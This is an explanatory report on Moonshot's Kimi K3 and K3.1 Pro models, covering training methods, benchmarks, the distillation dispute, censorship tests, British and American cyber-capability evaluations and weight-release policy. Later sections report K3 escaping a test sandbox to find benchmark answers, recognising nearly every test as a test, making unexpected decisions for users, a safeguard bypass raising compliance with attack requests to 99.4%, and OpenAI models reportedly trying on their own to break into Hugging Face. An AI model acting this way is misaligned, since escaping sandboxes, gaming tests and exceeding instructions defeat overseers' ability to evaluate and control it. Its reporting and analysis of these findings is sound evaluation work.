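With so many experts, a few tend to receive most of the tokens while others go unused and untrained. DeepSeek-V3 dealt with this by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed amount after every training step. With nearly 900 experts, a small adjustment takes too long and a large one overshoots, so K3 calculates the adjustment directly. If each expert should get 1,000 tokens from a batch, the method uses the margin by which each token was routed to an expert, or missed it, to find the adjustment that would send that expert 1,000 tokens.

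According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), all these changes, together with better data and training settings, improved "scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over K2, so the gain can't be credited to the new attention alone. Neurohive explains that K2's recipe needs about 2.5 times as much computation as K3's to reach the same prediction error on held-out text. This doesn't make K3 cheaper to run than K2, because K3 uses about three times as many parameters for each token. Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to ability. The Yandex team found that error on held-out training text was a poor predictor of how its own models would rank on benchmarks.

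After the main training, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to make nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and three levels of effort. An answer that exceeded its token budget scored −1. Moonshot then merged the nine by distillation, which means training one model using the outputs of another. The final model wrote its own answers, and the reward for each token was higher the more probability the relevant specialist gave that token relative to the final model.

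Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. In one later test, K3 cut the running time of the Attention Residuals kernel from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds.

### What "open" means

Besides K3's weights, Moonshot published six code repositories under permissive MIT or Apache licences. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, lists the repositories. Moonshot did not publish the training data, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. The weights have their own licence, which is stricter than K2's and requires large companies that sell access to the model to share revenue with Moonshot.

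K3's size is a further limit. The download is roughly 1.6 terabytes, split into 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. The model's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but only the experts' weights are stored that compactly. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips, so most users will have to rent access to it, though the open weights give them a choice of companies to rent from.

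American companies have still built on Kimi. In March 2026 the maker of the coding tool Cursor acknowledged that it had based its Composer 2 model on K2.5. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Cursor's maker, Airbnb and DoorDash as examples of American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. In their report, the chairs accept that the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, but they call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

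### How close K3 and K3.1 Pro came

Moonshot conceded at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models. The table shows some of the scores from K3's model card, in per cent. GLM-5.2 is another Chinese open-weight model.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
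| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |
| CritPt (research-level problems) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | – |

K3's lead on AA-LCR is an improvement over K2, which had trailed most rivals on long inputs. K3 was weakest on research-level questions. It also led Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, but Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

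Outside rankings roughly agree with Moonshot's. Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its combined index, behind Fable 5 at 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9 but well ahead of GLM-5.2 at 51.1. On WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages without knowing which model made them, K3 became the first open model to reach the top. It led Fable 5 by 44 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

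Kimi's launch post also lists faults in K3. The model can become erratic if a program fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it, or if a user switches to it mid-session. It may also make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear, which Moonshot attributes to the model's training on long, hard tasks.

K3.1 Pro followed in October. Kimi's post describes it as K3 with far more post-training, through reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Raschka notes that the 24 standard attention layers now use a method from DeepSeek in which a small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the layer attends only to those. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

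OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that K3.1 Pro was the best downloadable model and about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

### Investors and chips

Moonshot's valuation rose from $3.3 billion in August 2024 to $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, when it raised $500 million. It then reached $20 billion in May 2026, $35 billion in July, the month K3 launched, and about $50 billion in October, nearly twelve times its value ten months earlier. The company plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, which makes the dispute with Recurrent AI's investors more important because buyers will want to know who owns what.

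Moonshot is still short of computing power despite its new funding. Demand after K3's launch forced it to pause new subscriptions, and in 2024 demand for long context had taken Kimi offline. US export rules restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. One report, which is contested, said Moonshot gained access to Nvidia chips through Alibaba, one of its main investors.

Moonshot's own documents mention chips used to test K3, but they do not establish which chips trained it or who owned them. Moonshot ran some of the tests on the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with the export rules. For another test, Kimi's launch-day text named the more powerful H200, but a later version says only "Hopper", the family that includes both chips. Both versions also mention chips from an unnamed second maker.

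### The distillation dispute

Distillation is common in the field, and Moonshot used it to merge its own nine specialist models. The dispute is about training on a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot. Those exchanges concentrated on reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision. Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot from details of the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior employees.

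Anthropic made further accusations in September. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic sells models that compete with Kimi and has an interest in tighter controls on Chinese labs. It also holds the request logs, so outsiders cannot easily check its count. The agencies' advisory makes the accusations more credible, but how much more depends largely on how far it relies on evidence from the American labs themselves.

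Even if the February count is right, it does not show how much Moonshot gained. At 2,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text in K2's main training. But post-training needs far less data. K2 learned to use tools partly from tens of thousands of successful examples, and a few million exchanges with a stronger model is a lot by comparison, especially in the skills Kimi became known for.

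Distillation does not explain other parts of K3 well. Claude's answers contain no design for Kimi Delta Attention or Attention Residuals, and Yandex got gains from both in one of its own models. K3 also draws heavily on methods that DeepSeek published, including its compressed attention and its approach to balancing experts. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same model with and without the disputed data.

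In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

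## What Yang and Moonshot have said about AGI and safety, and what tests found

In the early-2024 interview where he argued for long context, Yang sorted AGI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is next-token prediction and scaling, which every lab shares. The middle layer holds two unsolved problems: how to represent everything in a single form, as a computer does with 0s and 1s, and how AI can improve itself. The top layer includes long context, planning and agents, and is where Yang expected companies to differ most.

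Yang was describing a self-sustaining process more than a level of ability, because a model that improved itself on its own data would keep turning electricity into intelligence. He thought this might also ease the energy problem. Training the largest models takes a huge cluster of chips in one place, but models can generate data at many sites, wherever there is power.

Yang treated AGI and a successful product as equally important goals. He expected that user data would eventually bring larger gains than a bigger base model, so he thought a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI.

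Yang came closest to discussing safety when the interviewer asked about Anthropic's emphasis on explaining how models work. He answered that explainability is fundamentally about trust, and that a model that almost never made things up would not need to explain itself. He was sure that more of the right data, including in post-training, could stop models from making things up.

Moonshot's later results fit that prediction so far. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the share of false claims on the company's own stress test fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, which had more post-training. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so everyday error rates should be lower. But accuracy is only part of trust, because a low error rate would not reveal whether a system that answers correctly is pursuing aims its developers never intended, which worries many researchers who study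 the insides of models.

### "Taste" and fear

Yang spoke about AGI again in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) briefly summarizes his talk, which was mostly technical. He argued that better agents would come from learning more from each token and handling longer contexts.

He also said that future models would need more "taste". He held that tokens from different models are not interchangeable, unlike electricity, which is the same whoever generates it. This qualifies the picture from 2024. If models differ in the kind of intelligence they produce, someone has to choose which kind to make, and more computing power does not settle that choice. Moonshot had already made some of these choices for K2, whose grading rules favoured a neutral tone and forbade flattery.

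Yang quoted a conversation with Kimi on why AGI development should continue. In ChinaTalk's paraphrase, giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and people cannot let fear stop progress. The argument is strongest against abandoning AGI for good, and much weaker against delaying a particular model, testing it first or keeping its weights private. It also assumes that developing AGI would not lower that upper bound. People who fear that AGI could escape human control reject this assumption, so they see concern for civilisation's future as a reason to slow down.

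### K2 Thinking and political censorship

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025. It found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model to date but trailed the leading American models, especially in hacking and software engineering. On CVE-Bench, one of two hacking tests, K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. On the other, Cybench, K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40.0%, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

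In CAISI's test, K2 Thinking also scored much lower on SWE-bench Verified than Moonshot had reported (56.2% instead of 71.3%). CAISI's set-up probably explains some of the gap, because Claude Opus 4 also scored lower in CAISI's test than in Moonshot's comparison (66.7% instead of 72.5%). But K2 Thinking scored 15 points lower and Opus 4 only about six, which suggests that Moonshot's way of running the test suited its own model.

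CAISI also tested for political censorship by asking questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has a known line and counting how many of the party's talking points the answers matched. K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese matched about 26%, roughly the same as those of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

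These figures describe the model itself, but Chinese chat services, including Kimi, also block some material with separate filters. People who run the downloaded weights can avoid those filters. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that models built from Moonshot's or DeepSeek's open weights do not always keep the censorship in those weights. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Open weights also let others remove a developer's safeguards.

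### The British and American test of K3

K3 drew more official attention than K2 Thinking had. Four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released a joint study of the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns partial credit for milestones, the last of which is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target.

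The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

The table shows the two institutes' results. It also includes the American average on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and GLM-5.2's code-execution result from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

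| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was thus the strongest open-weight model in the comparison but far behind the strongest closed ones. Its 32% on ExploitBench came entirely from partial credit. In the network test, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which raised its average, and the other nine ended around step 15. One success in ten shows that K3 can complete the attack, but it is too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds 2% or 40% of the time could produce the same result. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly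 defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it. The institutes based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, whose tasks all concern one piece of software, so the estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models. Moonshot was still hosting K3 itself at the time, which limited the tests the institutes could run.

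The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off because the study was meant to measure the most each model could do. The versions sold to the public have those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network. Since a would-be attacker also cares how much help a model will give, K3's disadvantage for that purpose is smaller than the scores suggest, though the study did not try to estimate by how much.

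### Behaviour under test

A hacking test measures a model's ability, but not how it behaves when nobody has told it to attack anything. Anzen Research examined that behaviour in K3 in a small independent audit after the weights came out. Its measures of misaligned behaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model. Some of the refusals it recorded came from the company hosting K3. A single rate of misbehaviour for K3 would therefore mean little without a description of the set-up.

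K3 also recognised nearly every test as a test, including in cases where it did nothing wrong. That makes good results harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test. Recognition alone does not show that K3 does so. To show that, researchers would have to compare its behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in situations it treats as real, which are hard to set up when it recognises nearly every test.

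In August K3 broke out of a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and found a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A score obtained that way does not measure the skill the benchmark is meant to test. The incident is also a safety concern because K3 crossed a boundary for a goal as ordinary as a better score. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so it could teach a model to look for such shortcuts, but one incident cannot establish that as the cause.

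### Taking hacking data out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as its post-training grew. Maier, who gives the fullest account of the company's response, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data from an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning problems. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the skill was a side effect of broad coding data. That conclusion fits the general data better than the reinforcement-learning problems, because somebody chose to include the security tasks.

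Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the filtered model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. In the company's internal test, a model has three attempts at each task to achieve arbitrary code execution using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%, so the filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

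The effect of the removal may be even less certain than it looks from those percentages. If each score is the share of tasks solved, all four fit a test with 21 tasks, where K3 solved 7, K3.1 Pro 17, V4.1-Flash 18 and the unfiltered version 19. The test could be larger, but any total below about 200 would have to be a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer than the unfiltered version, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the rise from 7 to 17. Extra post-training made the model far better at hacking, and removing the security data offset at most a small part of the gain.

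The 81% does not imply a similar score on the British and American test. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of ExploitBench's 41. Moonshot's test covers different software, gives the model a hint, and may be easier. K3.1 Pro's score on ExploitBench would better show how far it has closed the gap with American models.

Removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because getting past a model's refusals does not restore a skill it never learned. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. These rates measure how often the model was willing to help, not whether its answers were correct or useful. Moonshot's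 own test, though, shows that the released model still has considerable hacking skill.

Data removal also can't stop someone with any open model's weights and enough computing power from training the missing skill back in. This is expensive for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, so data removal is a bigger obstacle to a lone criminal than to a well-funded group.

### The principle for releasing weights

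Moonshot explained the removal by saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). According to Maier, Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro met this standard because it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now offers the weights for download.

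This standard is relative, so it sets no fixed level of hacking skill that would be too dangerous to publish. Whenever closed models improve, Moonshot may release models with more of that skill. Three months is also shorter than the recent gap between open and closed models, so a developer could follow Moonshot's rule and still narrow the gap. UK AISI found that two earlier Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before them, according to Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

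The standard also treats open and closed models of the same capability as equally risky. A company that hosts a closed model can monitor its use, ban accounts and update its safeguards. AsiaOne notes that an open model's developer has much less ability to do any of this once the files have spread, and Constantin points out that nobody can recall them. An open model could therefore be less capable than frontier models and still be the most capable one that an attacker can use without supervision.

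Moonshot argues for publishing anyway because open models help defenders. It says they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. It also argues that capability should spread gradually. There is some evidence that open models help defenders. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI models, acting on their own, tried to break into Hugging Face in July, the company fought them off with the help of open-weight models. A defender may also be unwilling to send private code to an outside company, and with open weights it doesn't have to, provided it has enough chips to run the model.

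The data removal conflicts with the defenders' case. People have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so removing security data probably makes K3.1 Pro worse at audits too. Moonshot's test measures only exploitation. A second test, of how many flaws each version finds and correctly repairs, would show whether the removal hinders attackers more than defenders.

Moonshot has a better argument for this particular release because attackers could already use V4.1-Flash, an open model that scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro may therefore have added little to what they could do. The unfiltered version scored higher than V4.1-Flash, which gives the removal a purpose even if its effect was small. All of this depends on an internal test that Moonshot has not published. Outsiders can now test the released weights themselves, but they cannot repeat the comparison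 with the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot has.

The Chinese government may set a stricter rule. A week before the launch, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have removed the data before the proposal appeared, though it may have seen such rules coming. If the final rules count published weights as exports, a Chinese company may no longer be able to release a model as skilled as K3.1 Pro just because it is less capable than the best closed models.
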